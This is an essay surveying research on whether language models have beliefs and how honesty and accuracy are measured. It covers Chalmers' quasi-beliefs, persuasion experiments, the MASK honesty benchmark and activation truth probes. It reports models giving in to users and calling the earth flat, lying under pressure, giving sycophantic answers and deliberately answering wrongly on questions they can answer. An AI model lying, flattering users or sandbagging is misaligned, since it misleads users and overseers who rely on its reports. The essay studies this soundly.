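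In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that a chatbot's falsehoods are bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations. They object that "hallucination" suggests the system was trying to perceive the world and failed. They distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is anything said without concern for its truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They think ChatGPT's output, whether true or false, is at least soft bullshit, because its purpose is to produce convincing text and not to report facts.

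One problem is that a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and nobody calls its readings bullshit. If we leave out the bullshitter's attitude to truth, the charge is only that the truth played no part in producing the sentence, which is true of some outputs and not others. DeepSeek-V3 would presumably have guessed the same three birthdays for Adam Kalai whatever his real birthday was, so those guesses were bullshit in this sense. But an assistant's answer about the shape of the earth does depend on the facts, although only through other people. If the earth were flat, geographers would have written that it was, raters would have believed them, and assistants would now say so.

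Hicks, Humphries and Slater could insist that only the system's purpose matters, not whether its answers depend on the facts. But developers also train assistants to be accurate, so producing convincing text is no longer an assistant's only purpose. The charge is most convincing for the invented date, which the model gives without having any information about it.

The concession could be any of the last three kinds in the table. If the assistant still registers that the earth is round but agrees to please the user, it is doing something close to lying. If the user's insistence has changed what it registers, it has made a sincere error. If the earth's shape no longer influences the answer, it is bullshitting. The wording may be identical in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires tests that separate honesty from accuracy. Playing a role on request is none of these, because the user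 knows that the assistant isn't presenting the sentence as true.

### Quasi-beliefs

Lies and sincere errors both require beliefs, and there is no agreement on whether models have any. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes a debate between inflationists, who accept at least some everyday mental descriptions of models, and deflationists, who accept none. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that a system has a "quasi-belief" that the earth is flat if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists would call this a belief. Chalmers doesn't claim that this is what belief is, so even a deflationist can agree that a model has quasi-beliefs.

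*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers as saying that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a Roomba robot vacuum has them if it carries a map of the apartment, and one of them becomes false when somebody moves the sofa. False quasi-beliefs should be easy to find in language models too. If a model trained on the false documents calls the earth flat, plans journeys on a flat map and explains away photographs from space, it quasi-believes that the earth is flat, whether or not it really believes it.

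A made-up claim can also become a quasi-belief. In an example from Lederman and Mahowald, a model makes up the claim that Lu, a professor of French history, teaches at Harvard. It may then place Lu's office in Cambridge, which we could have predicted by attributing to it the belief that Lu teaches at Harvard. An assistant that has just given 7 March as the botanist's birthday will probably give her star sign as Pisces if asked. In another conversation, it might give 15 June and Gemini instead.

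Chalmers would attribute these quasi-beliefs to different quasi-agents. On his account, you talk to a thread, a series of steps that each continue the conversation from the one before. He rules out the model because weights do nothing by themselves, and a particular computer because the company can move your conversation from one machine to another. So one thread can quasi-believe in 7 March and another in 15 June without contradiction. A commenter on pauldfr's blog similarly suspects that talk of role play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model, when each conversation has an agent with its own.

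Congdon objects that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse as soon as you tell it to play a villain, so "quasi-belief" describes a prediction for one context and not a psychological state. But an actor's lines also change with the script, and we don't attribute the villain's beliefs to the actor. If the assistant says the earth is round again as soon as the game ends, the natural interpretation is that it was pretending. Congdon's objection is more troubling for the concession, where there is no script and no moment at which a game began. Chalmers allows that models lack quasi-beliefs where their behaviour is too inconsistent, but thinks their behaviour is consistent enough to support many quasi-beliefs.

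Quasi-beliefs depend on behaviour, so a false one doesn't show that anything inside the model misrepresents the earth. The false documents might lead one model to represent the earth as flat and another to play a flat-earther all the time. If both always gave the same answers, they would have the same false quasi-belief, but only the first would have a false internal state. A false quasi-belief also doesn't show that a model is wrong by its own standards, because we attribute the quasi-belief by interpreting the model.

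## Behavioural tests of what models hold true

A factual benchmark gives a model questions with known answers and counts the replies that don't match. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four models with a scoring rule that gave one point for a right answer and took away three for a wrong one. The questions stated the penalty, but all four models scored below zero, so each was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions it answered. The error rate depends on how hard the questions are, and all four developers have released newer models since.

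An error on such a test is any answer that doesn't match the answer key, whatever caused it. If a model wrongly gives the botanist's birthday as 7 March, it gets the same mark whether it picked the date at random, learned it from a mistaken biography, or would have given a different user the right date. Only the mistaken biography is likely to have given the model a settled but wrong view. To tell these cases apart using outputs alone, researchers have to ask the model again in different words, after arguing against its first answer, or when something seems to depend on the answer.

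### Arguing a model out of a round earth

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether there is any claim that a model will not give up within a conversation. They think people hold some beliefs this firmly, and they call these core beliefs. You would readily change your mind about where a friend lives if someone told you she had moved out of Germany, but you would not accept that the earth is flat, even if you couldn't answer the arguments for it. They count a model as believing a claim if it asserts the claim consistently, gives relevant reasons for it and draws the appropriate conclusions from it.

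The researchers chose one falsehood from each of five subjects. For science it was that the earth is flat, for history that NASA staged the Apollo moon landing, for geography that Spain's capital is Barcelona, for biology that evolution is false, and for mathematics that 2 + 2 = 5. Each conversation opened with one of these, and the model rejected it. The researchers then worked through what they call an adversarial dialogue tree, which has four kinds of move, choosing each move based on the model's last reply.

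| Kind of move | What the researchers argue |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | The model only repeats training data that it can't check, so it doesn't know that the earth is round |
| Relational | Partners trust each other, so the model should take the user's word over anonymous texts |
| Concession exploitation | The model has admitted that it lacks certainty, so it should suspend judgement or settle on 50% |
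| Meta-argumentative | The model keeps conceding a point and then escaping its consequences, so it isn't really reasoning |

None of these moves is evidence about the shape of the earth. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as capitulating if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement about the truth, but not if it only discussed the falsehood as a hypothesis. They planned five conversations for each model and claim, and recorded a failure if the model capitulated in any of them.

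The first tests used eight models released by October 2025, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All eight gave in, typically after three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough to make each of them do so. In one flat-earth dialogue, the user asks GPT-4o for "faithful leaning", which means trusting the user's judgement over its own. GPT-4o agrees that the earth is flat and describes a world where ships recede without dipping below the horizon and the sun circles overhead like a lamp.

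In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with eight successor models, and the results were more mixed. When the user told DeepSeek Reasoner to choose between trusting the user and its training texts, it chose the user and stated that the earth is flat. GPT-5-mini gave in on all five claims. GPT-5.2 offered to reason from the premise that the earth is flat but refused to affirm it as fact. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the steps of the manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended the conversation when the user applied the same kind of pressure about 2 + 2.

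It is less clear whether these last three models ever gave in. Sokol and colleagues report in the paper that every model that had resisted eventually capitulated to meta-argumentative moves, but in a supplement they report that the three flagships resisted in all five subjects, and that GPT-5.2 didn't capitulate once in 65 turns. Perhaps the supplement describes the scripted moves, and the paper also includes arguments the researchers improvised. The supplement does include one concession by GPT-5.2, but only after the researchers had given it a "friendly" personality. After a long philosophical argument about the Apollo landing, the model concluded that it had no justified degree of confidence either way, and offered 50% if the user insisted on a number.

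### What giving in shows

Sokol and colleagues originally concluded that all current models lack core beliefs. In a revised version, they claim only to have found conversations in which models abandoned these particular commitments. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim, because a single failure in five conversations shows that a model sometimes abandons a claim, but not how often. Many people would fail by the same criterion. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, about three quarters of participants agreed at least once with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Sokol and colleagues didn't test any people with their dialogues, so their contrast between models and humans rests on theories of human belief.

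A model that gives in to pressure might have had no belief about the earth's shape, a weak belief that was changed by the conversation, or a firm belief that it stopped expressing in order to please the user. Before the pressure began, the models firmly rejected the falsehoods and readily gave evidence when challenged, so it is hard to argue that they had no belief by the researchers' own definition.

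Several of the transcripts suggest that the model was only going along with the user. In the arithmetic dialogue, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed to adopt the user's perspective, but described its replies as "commitments within our dialogue" and not as claims about the world outside. GPT-5-mini accepted a flat earth "for our purposes". Gemini 3 Pro stated that evolution is false, but retracted the claim when the user demanded that it repeat it without caveats, and said it had been trying to fit in with the user's framework. If the conversation had changed the model's view of evolution, it would be odd for another demand for agreement to change it back. But a model's explanation of an earlier answer is only more output, and may not describe what caused that answer.

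GPT-4o's description of a flat world is also ambiguous. In the original version, Sokol and colleagues treated it as a sign that the new claim had spread to other beliefs, as it would in a person. In the revised version, they acknowledge that the model could also be reasoning from a supposition, which doesn't require believing it. A better test would give the model a later task in the same conversation that depends on the earth's shape but not on agreeing with the user, such as calculating sunrise times for two cities. If a model that had just called the earth flat assumed a round earth in its calculation, its agreement would look superficial.

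GPT-5.2's 50% is different again, because it never said that the landing was fake. A philosophy student may concede in a seminar that she can't prove to a sceptic that there is an external world, and still believe in it when she leaves to catch her bus. To tell whether GPT-5.2 was making a similar concession, we would need to know whether the 50% affected its other answers, for example whether it would still date the landing to 1969 when helping with a history essay.

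Even if models have no core beliefs, they could still misrepresent things. Your belief that your friend lives in Germany is false if she has moved, even if you would readily give it up. Similarly, a model that can be persuaded within six turns to stop saying the earth is round may have represented the earth correctly until then. Resisting persuasion doesn't show that a model represents anything, either. Sokol and colleagues suspect that the newer models resist because of training against misinformation rather than because they have a stable picture of the world, and they acknowledge that behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations.

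### How quickly answers change

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied whether and when models change their answers. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and whether a post was hateful, all of which GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence. Each of six models answered a question and then received up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. The messages repeated the claim or appealed to logic, authority or emotion.

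After each message, the researchers put the original question to the model again and read its answer from the probabilities of the first token. They left this check out of the conversation so it couldn't affect later replies. They didn't rely on the model's reply to the message, because a model can reject an argument in words and still answer the question differently.

The table gives the average point at which the answer changed. A change after the first message counts as 1, a change at a final direct question counts as 5, and an answer that never changed counts as 6.

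| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, made 82.5% of its changes after the first message. On general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini kept its right answer through four messages on 84% of questions, while Llama 3.2-3B did so on only 4.3%. Size didn't reliably predict resistance, though, since the smaller Qwen model resisted better on average than the larger one. None of the six was a frontier model, so these figures don't show how easily the best current models change their answers.

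People tend to hold an attitude more firmly after expressing it repeatedly, so Huang and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. This made the models less resistant to persuasion on average in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and topic. For Qwen 2.5-7B, persuasion failed on 61.1% of questions about hateful posts without the ratings and 4.9% with them. Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B were often more resistant with the ratings. When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence started at about 4.2 and declined with each message. The decline could reflect a weakening belief, but a model imitating somebody who is gradually being persuaded would produce the same ratings.

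Another of their results suggests that a model can retain its original answer even when persuasion changes what it says. Huang and colleagues took questions on which some form of persuasion had worked and added an instruction to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments. GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60.1% to 95.0%. The instruction contains no facts that would help answer the questions, so the model must either have still been able to pick out the correct answer with the arguments in front of it or have simply stuck to its first answer. Either way, it could still give the right answer despite the arguments. Llama 3.2-3B improved only from 9.1% to 24.5%. It may have lost track of the correct answer, or it may just be worse at following instructions.

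Models also change their positions without anybody trying to mislead them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and questions about safety. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. GPT-5's rate rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it by giving it information. In another experiment, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, and Grok 4 then changed sides on 27.2% of political questions. Grok 4 only read the texts as part of its input, although AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes it as having been trained on them. Its weights stayed the same, so a new conversation would start from the old position.

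Geng and colleagues also gave models tasks in which the choice of a tool or an action implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated position (40.0% against 24.9%), while GPT-5 changed its stated position more often than its actions (54.7% against 40.6%). If a model says one thing and does another, we can't tell from its behaviour which reflects what it holds true.

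These findings don't transfer easily to the shape of the earth, because moral and political questions rarely have agreed answers, and changing your mind about one after ten rounds of argument may be reasonable. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with questions that have known answers to find out whether ordinary conversation weakens a model's grasp of facts.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

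When a model calls the earth flat under pressure, it helps to know what it would say without the pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models by making this comparison. It treats a model's answer in neutral conditions as its belief, and what it says under pressure as its statement. It then judges accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the statement with the belief.

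A model that answers "round" to a neutral question and "flat" under pressure is accurate but dishonest. One that answers "flat" both times, as a model trained on false documents might, is inaccurate but honest. A model that answered "flat" to a neutral question and "round" under pressure would be lying, even though that second answer is true.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each pairs a proposition whose answer is known, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a situation that a person wrote to give the model a reason to misstate the answer. For example, the model might be drafting a press statement for an organisation that would prefer a different figure. Ren and colleagues left out situations that offer new evidence, because those might reasonably change the model's belief. Sokol and colleagues, by contrast, used sceptical arguments that were meant to change it.

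To establish what a model believes, the researchers ask it a neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions to check whether the answers are consistent. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. Another language model then identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares those answers. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated procedure on 86.4% of them.

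Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model whose results they display was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but not more honest (−0.60). When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was a lie, its answer matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time.

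Later models have done much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, scores each model's honesty as the percentage of examples in which it doesn't lie. The scores range from about 42 to 96. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.9. Such large differences between capable models suggest that honesty under pressure depends heavily on how developers train them, as Ren and colleagues also concluded.

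But a model also gets a high honesty score if it has no consistent beliefs to contradict. A program that answered every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin would score about 97, just above the best model on the leaderboard. To be credited with a belief, it has to give the same answer three times and then two related answers that fit, which happens 1 time in 16. Its statement under pressure contradicts that belief half the time, so the test counts a lie in 1 case in 32. Its accuracy would be terrible, but that is a separate score. A commenter on *The MASK Benchmark*, a LessWrong post about the research, pointed out that small models presumably lack beliefs more often, so this way of scoring exaggerates how much honesty declines as models get bigger. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, and reports that evasions and missing beliefs together make up about 25–35% of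 responses.

Calling every mismatch a lie is also a problem. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the audience to accept. They don't test for this intention, but try to build it into the situations. About a fifth of the private examples ask a model to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, which is very close to the forum post. A model that keeps to the falsehood may have predicted the text well, and it is doing what the user asked. Whether it has also lied depends on whether the words count as its own assertion.

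The benchmark's most important assumption is that a neutral question reveals what a model believes. Ren and colleagues defend this by noting that models often answer related questions consistently, and that larger models do so more often. But developers also train models to answer neutral questions in particular ways. Suppose a company trained an assistant to deny some fact whenever anybody asked about it, even indirectly. The benchmark would record the denial as the assistant's belief. If the assistant then admitted the fact under pressure, the benchmark would count that answer as a lie.

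### What a steady false answer could be

Behavioural tests are good at showing that a false answer is not a settled error. If the botanist's birthday changes each time we ask, the model was probably guessing. If an assistant calls the earth flat only while the user is pressing it, the answer depends on the pressure. Incentives can also lead a model to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user intends to misuse them. On an ordinary benchmark, these answers would look like ignorance, but changing the apparent purpose of the question shows that the model can answer correctly.

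Suppose a model trained on the false documents passes all these tests. It says the earth is flat in every new conversation, gives compatible answers about horizons and flight times, and keeps its answer when we argue with it or give it a reason to change. MASK would classify it as honest but inaccurate. Of the behaviour described here, this is the best candidate for an error by the model's own standard. But the model might still be consistently predicting what a character would say, if the documents taught it that the assistant it plays is a flat-earther.

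We could ask a model trained to say the earth is flat to play an astronomer instead. If it gave correct sunrise times for places all over the world, we would know it could still calculate with a round earth. But a sincere flat-earther who had studied astronomy could do the same, just as an atheist can explain a religious doctrine. So correct answers wouldn't show that the model had only been playing a flat-earther. Wrong answers wouldn't show that it represents the earth as flat either, because the training might have damaged its ability to play astronomers.

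The text a language model continues always suggests a speaker and a situation, so researchers can't find out what the model says when it isn't playing to an audience, as we might try to do with a person. They can vary the situation and look for answers that stay the same. If an answer stayed the same across every situation they tried, an interpretationist would say that the model believes it and that there is nothing further to discover. On theories that make belief depend on a state's history or structure, there is more to discover, because the model could give the same answers whether its representation of the earth is distorted or is accurate but plays no part in what its character says.

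## Probes for truth in a model's activations

When researchers can't tell from a model's behaviour whether its representation of the earth is distorted, or accurate but unused, they can look at its activations. They usually do this with a truth probe, a classifier trained to estimate from the activations whether a sentence the model is reading is true.

### How to build a probe

Researchers start with several hundred sentences whose truth nobody disputes, half of them true ("Paris is in France") and half false ("Paris is in Japan"). They run each sentence through the model and save the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, because by then the network has been able to draw on the whole sentence. For Qwen2-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, this gives a list of 3,584 numbers, $h$. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a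 probability:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training the probe means finding weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that fit the labels. The language model doesn't change. A common shortcut is to average the activations for the true sentences and for the false ones separately, and use the direction from one average to the other as $w$. Suppose each sentence had only two activations, and the true sentences averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). The averages differ only in the first number, so the probe uses only that number. It classifies a new sentence at (2.6, 5) as true, because 2.6 is closer to 3 than to 1.

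The researchers then test the probe on new sentences, preferably about other topics, since a probe trained and tested on cities may have learned a pattern that holds only for cities. They usually report a score called AUC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that tends to rate false sentences above true ones scores below 0.5. The decimal scores below are all AUCs.

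*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that classified statements as true or false with 94% accuracy from the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. It concludes that the model determines the truth in its early to middle layers, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model was unable to determine the right one. But the probe directly shows only that the activations differ between the true and false sentences in the test, and those sentences may differ in ways other than truth.

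A powerful probe could also work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on random labels. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports such a check on DeepSeek-R1, using probes trained to predict which multiple-choice answer the model would eventually give. A probe that could combine activations from several tokens was right 88% of the time, but only 28% of the time when trained on random labels, which was no better than chance. A simple linear probe was right only 32% of the time, so a probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing. These probes also had an advantage over truth probes, because they predicted a fact about the model, its final answer, whereas truth probes are trained on labels that come from the experimenters.

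### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false, and reported high accuracy in telling them apart. Burns and colleagues used no truth labels and looked for a direction in the activations that gave a statement and its negation opposite scores, as a direction for truth should. Marks and Tegmark used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and tested the resulting direction on different sets of statements.

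Levinstein and Herrmann found that the first two methods failed on negations. Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann negated a set of common facts, the probe's accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when its training had included other negated sentences.

A probe could do well on the original data by detecting associated words, such as "Paris", "capital" and "France" in the true statement "Paris is the capital of France". But the same words appear in the false statement "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe that relied only on such associations would get nearly every negated statement wrong, rather than about half of them, so this can't be the whole explanation. Still, a probe that detected truth should have classified negated statements correctly.

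The method of Burns and colleagues has a different weakness. It requires a statement and its negation to get opposite scores, but many properties besides truth meet that requirement. "Most Westerners believe it" meets it about as well as "it is true". Swapping the scores for true and false would also meet it, so the method can't determine which end of the direction stands for truth.

### Four conditions

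*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), by the same two philosophers, proposes four conditions that a better probe should look for. An internal state should meet each one to some degree before we call it belief-like. The examples in the last column apply the conditions to the shape of the earth.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where we would expect the model to be right | It marks "the earth is round" as true |
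| Coherence | It respects logic and does not depend on wording | It marks "the earth is not round" as false |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | A probe trained on cities also works on planets |
| Use | The model uses it as a belief to work out its output | Changing it changes the sunrise times the model calculates |

Jacqueline Harding proposed a further condition for activations to represent grammar, which is that they can also misrepresent it. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this condition redundant for truth, because a state that marks sentences as true or false can always mark one wrongly. If a model's internal state marked "the earth is flat" as true, it would misrepresent the sentence. But to conclude this, we first have to know that the mark stands for truth rather than something like "most people believe this".

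Herrmann and Levinstein want to establish a method on claims a model should get right and then use it to find the model's mistakes, so the accuracy condition need not rule out the errors we are looking for. They compare this to interpreting a foreign language. You can't work out what a speaker means unless you assume that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but once you understand her you can discover that she is wrong about monetary policy. For models trained on specially made data, they suggest asking whether the beliefs would be reasonable given that training, instead of whether they are accurate. This is relevant to models trained on the false documents, which might be wrong about something obvious because of that training.

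### Truth and common misconceptions

Popular opinion is right about the shape of the earth, but it can also be wrong, as in the common misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They gave each model a question with an answer someone else had written, and recorded the model's activations at the last token. They trained probes on the benchmark's labels and tested them on questions left out of training. The probes scored from 0.80 on the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.97 on Llama-3.2-3B.

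The researchers could classify answers about as well without a trained probe. They used the labels to reduce the activations to a few dimensions, usually between 2 and 8, and averaged them separately for correct and incorrect answers. They then checked which average a new answer was closer to.

They then compared this measure with simply asking Qwen2-7B whether the answer was correct and recording the probability it gave to "Yes". They used 500 examples from each of four sets of questions:

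| Questions | Asking the model | Distance from the two averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Asking the model and reading its activations worked about equally well on ordinary questions. On misconceptions, asking the model did no better than chance, while its activations separated most of the correct answers from the incorrect ones. The size of the gap depends on the details of the comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, asking the same model about TruthfulQA scores 0.64 and a trained probe scores 0.94.

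Comparing the activation measure with Qwen2-7B's "Yes" isn't entirely fair, because the measure was trained on hundreds of labelled examples and the "Yes" had none. The comparison therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has the right answer and outputs the wrong one. We would also need to know what the labels contributed.

The labelled examples can't have supplied the answers. With only 25 of them, the activation measure scored 0.78 on Qwen2-7B, and with 400 it scored 0.91. Twenty-five examples about other things couldn't have taught it the capital of Australia, so the activations must already have differed between correct and incorrect answers, in a way that carried over to new questions.

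But the labels determined which difference the measure looked for. Cho and colleagues also tried features that require no labels, such as the overall size of the activations, and these scored only 0.51–0.62 on the three models for which they give figures. Probes trained to predict a model's uncertainty couldn't separate correct from incorrect answers either. The method of Burns and colleagues, which doesn't use truth labels, scored 0.80 on Qwen2-7B. This suggests that the difference is fairly prominent in that model, but it doesn't show that the difference is one of truth.

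An astrologer might be able to tell whether an astronomer or another astrologer wrote a sentence about the planets. If she saw 25 sentences with the astronomers' marked as correct, she could sort hundreds more in the same way. Her sorting would be an excellent guide to the truth, but she would still believe in astrology. Qwen2-7B's activations might similarly distinguish what a debunking article would say from what people commonly say, without representing the article's claims as true. The probe would then have learned from its labels which kind of statement to classify as true.

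Cho and colleagues write that on these questions the output encodes "the belief rather than its correctness". If so, the model believes the misconception, and the probe detects something else. They also leave open what their few dimensions represent. The scores of 0.48 and 0.93 could therefore come from a model that represents Canberra as the capital but outputs Sydney, or from one that represents Sydney as the capital and also represents that experts disagree.

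The false answers in TruthfulQA are misconceptions, so a probe could score well by giving low ratings to claims that people often repeat. Such a probe should do badly on ordinary questions, where the common answer is usually right. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did transfer badly to the other three sets, with average scores between 0.39 and 0.66. Mistral-7B's 0.39 is below chance, as we would expect from a probe for unpopularity, but Qwen2-7B's 0.66 is above it. Training on several sets together raised Qwen2-7B's average to 0.91. This shows that a single direction can work for several sets of questions, but the labels again helped to choose it.

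A more informative test would run in the opposite direction, training a probe only on ordinary facts, where truth and popular opinion agree, and then applying it to misconceptions without further labels. The probe would score Canberra higher than Sydney as Australia's capital if it had learned truth, and Sydney higher if it had learned what people say.

The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. A probe given only the length of an answer scored 0.54, and the normal probe still scored 0.93 on paraphrases it was not trained on. But correcting a misconception often involves denying something, and paraphrasing the correction keeps the denial. A probe could therefore use this difference in style, which would not help it on questions where true and false answers have the same form.

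### Answers lost on the way out

A model can compute the right answer and still output the wrong one for a mundane reason, such as answering "YES" to every question. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems, each with a proposed conclusion (*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, 2026). Half the conclusions followed from the premises, and half contained a single change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right half the time, while a probe on its activations scored 0.96.

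But the model's output probabilities contained most of the same information. The model always gave "YES" a higher probability than "NO", and the margin was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the problems by this margin gave a score of 0.89 without any probe. Requiring a larger margin before counting the answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the margin.

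AUC depends only on how a method ranks the answers, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the result on misconceptions. Qwen2-7B's score of 0.48 means that its probabilities for "Yes" were almost useless for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

The wording of a question can also interfere with a probe. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, distinguish a model's judgment (its internal assessment) from its verdict (the answer it outputs). They trained a probe on activations from models asked "Is the proposed answer correct?", and it scored 0.815 on average across 14 combinations of models and datasets. When they changed "correct" to "incorrect", the score fell to 0.650. The proposed answers were the same, so the original probe fails the coherence condition.

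To repair the probe, the researchers compared the model's activations for the same question and answer under different instructions. Only the instructions differed, so they attributed consistent differences in the activations to how the model had to express its answer, and removed the corresponding directions from the probe. This step used neither correctness labels nor the negated correctness question. The probe's score under that question rose to 0.802, almost as high as that of a probe trained directly on it.

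Jang and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' ordinary verdicts instead of the benchmark's labels. After the same correction, it could recover those verdicts even when the negated question led a model to express the opposite judgment. Because these labels come from the model, they avoid the worry about the experimenters' standard. But the probe detects what the model would ordinarily answer, whether or not that answer is true. If a model ordinarily says yes to Sydney, the probe should favour Sydney too.

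### What else a probe might track

A probe trained on textbook facts could learn any property that those facts share. The table compares truth with four alternatives, using sentences that have one property but not the other.

| Sentence and setting | Is it true? | Do most people say it? | Would this author say it? | Do the words often occur together? | Could the model recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
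| "The earth is round", in a textbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The earth is not round", in a textbook | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| "The earth is flat", on a flat-earth forum | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a claim people make |
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia", in a quiz player's wrong answer | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a common mistake |
| The correct distance between two obscure islands, in a ship's log | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

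To test whether probes detect truth or what an author would say, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user would then expect false statements, so they labelled the true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that detected literal truth regardless of context would score close to 0, because it would rank almost every pair the wrong way round, while one that detected what the user expected would score close to 1. Their probes, trained on ordinary statements, scored about 0.55, so the pretence seems to have removed most of the difference between true and false statements that the probes relied on.

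Ying and colleagues also cite a study by Long and colleagues (2025) in which, when a model was instructed to deceive, probes tracked the output it was told to give rather than the facts. Models can probably represent both. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used stories in which a character's belief might be true or false. Probes on some components of Mistral-7B predicted the character's belief, or that of an all-knowing observer, with more than 75% accuracy. A probe trained only on sentences whose writers are right could learn to detect either the truth or the writer's belief, so it might mark "the earth is flat" as true in a forum post because the writer believes it.

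Even good transfer between subjects doesn't settle what a probe tracks. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and each worked well on the other four. But the fiction set includes sentences such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true only in the story. A direction that marks both this sentence and a fact about boiling water as true may track whether a sentence fits what the relevant texts say. If so, it could also mark "the earth is flat" as true when the relevant texts come from a flat-earth forum.

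The same probes did poorly on a version of the concession. The researchers asked a model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the new answer a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth, excluding ethics, scored 0.62 at detecting these answers in Llama-70B and 0.59 in Llama-8B, compared with 0.74 in the base version of each model.

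If a model continues to represent its first answer as true while agreeing with the user, a truth probe should mark the new answer as false, but these probes mostly didn't. Perhaps the user had changed what the model represented as true, or the probes had learned something that doesn't cover this kind of falsehood. A probe trained on all the sets together did recognise when the model switched answers, so the activations contain some sign of the switch, but that sign could reflect giving in to the user rather than saying something false.

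A high score from a probe trained on everything at once is also weaker evidence of uniformity than it appears, because a linear probe can add together several narrow directions, such as one for science questions and another for pleasing users. Ying and colleagues suggest this as one reason such general directions were useful for detecting falsehoods but not for changing outputs.

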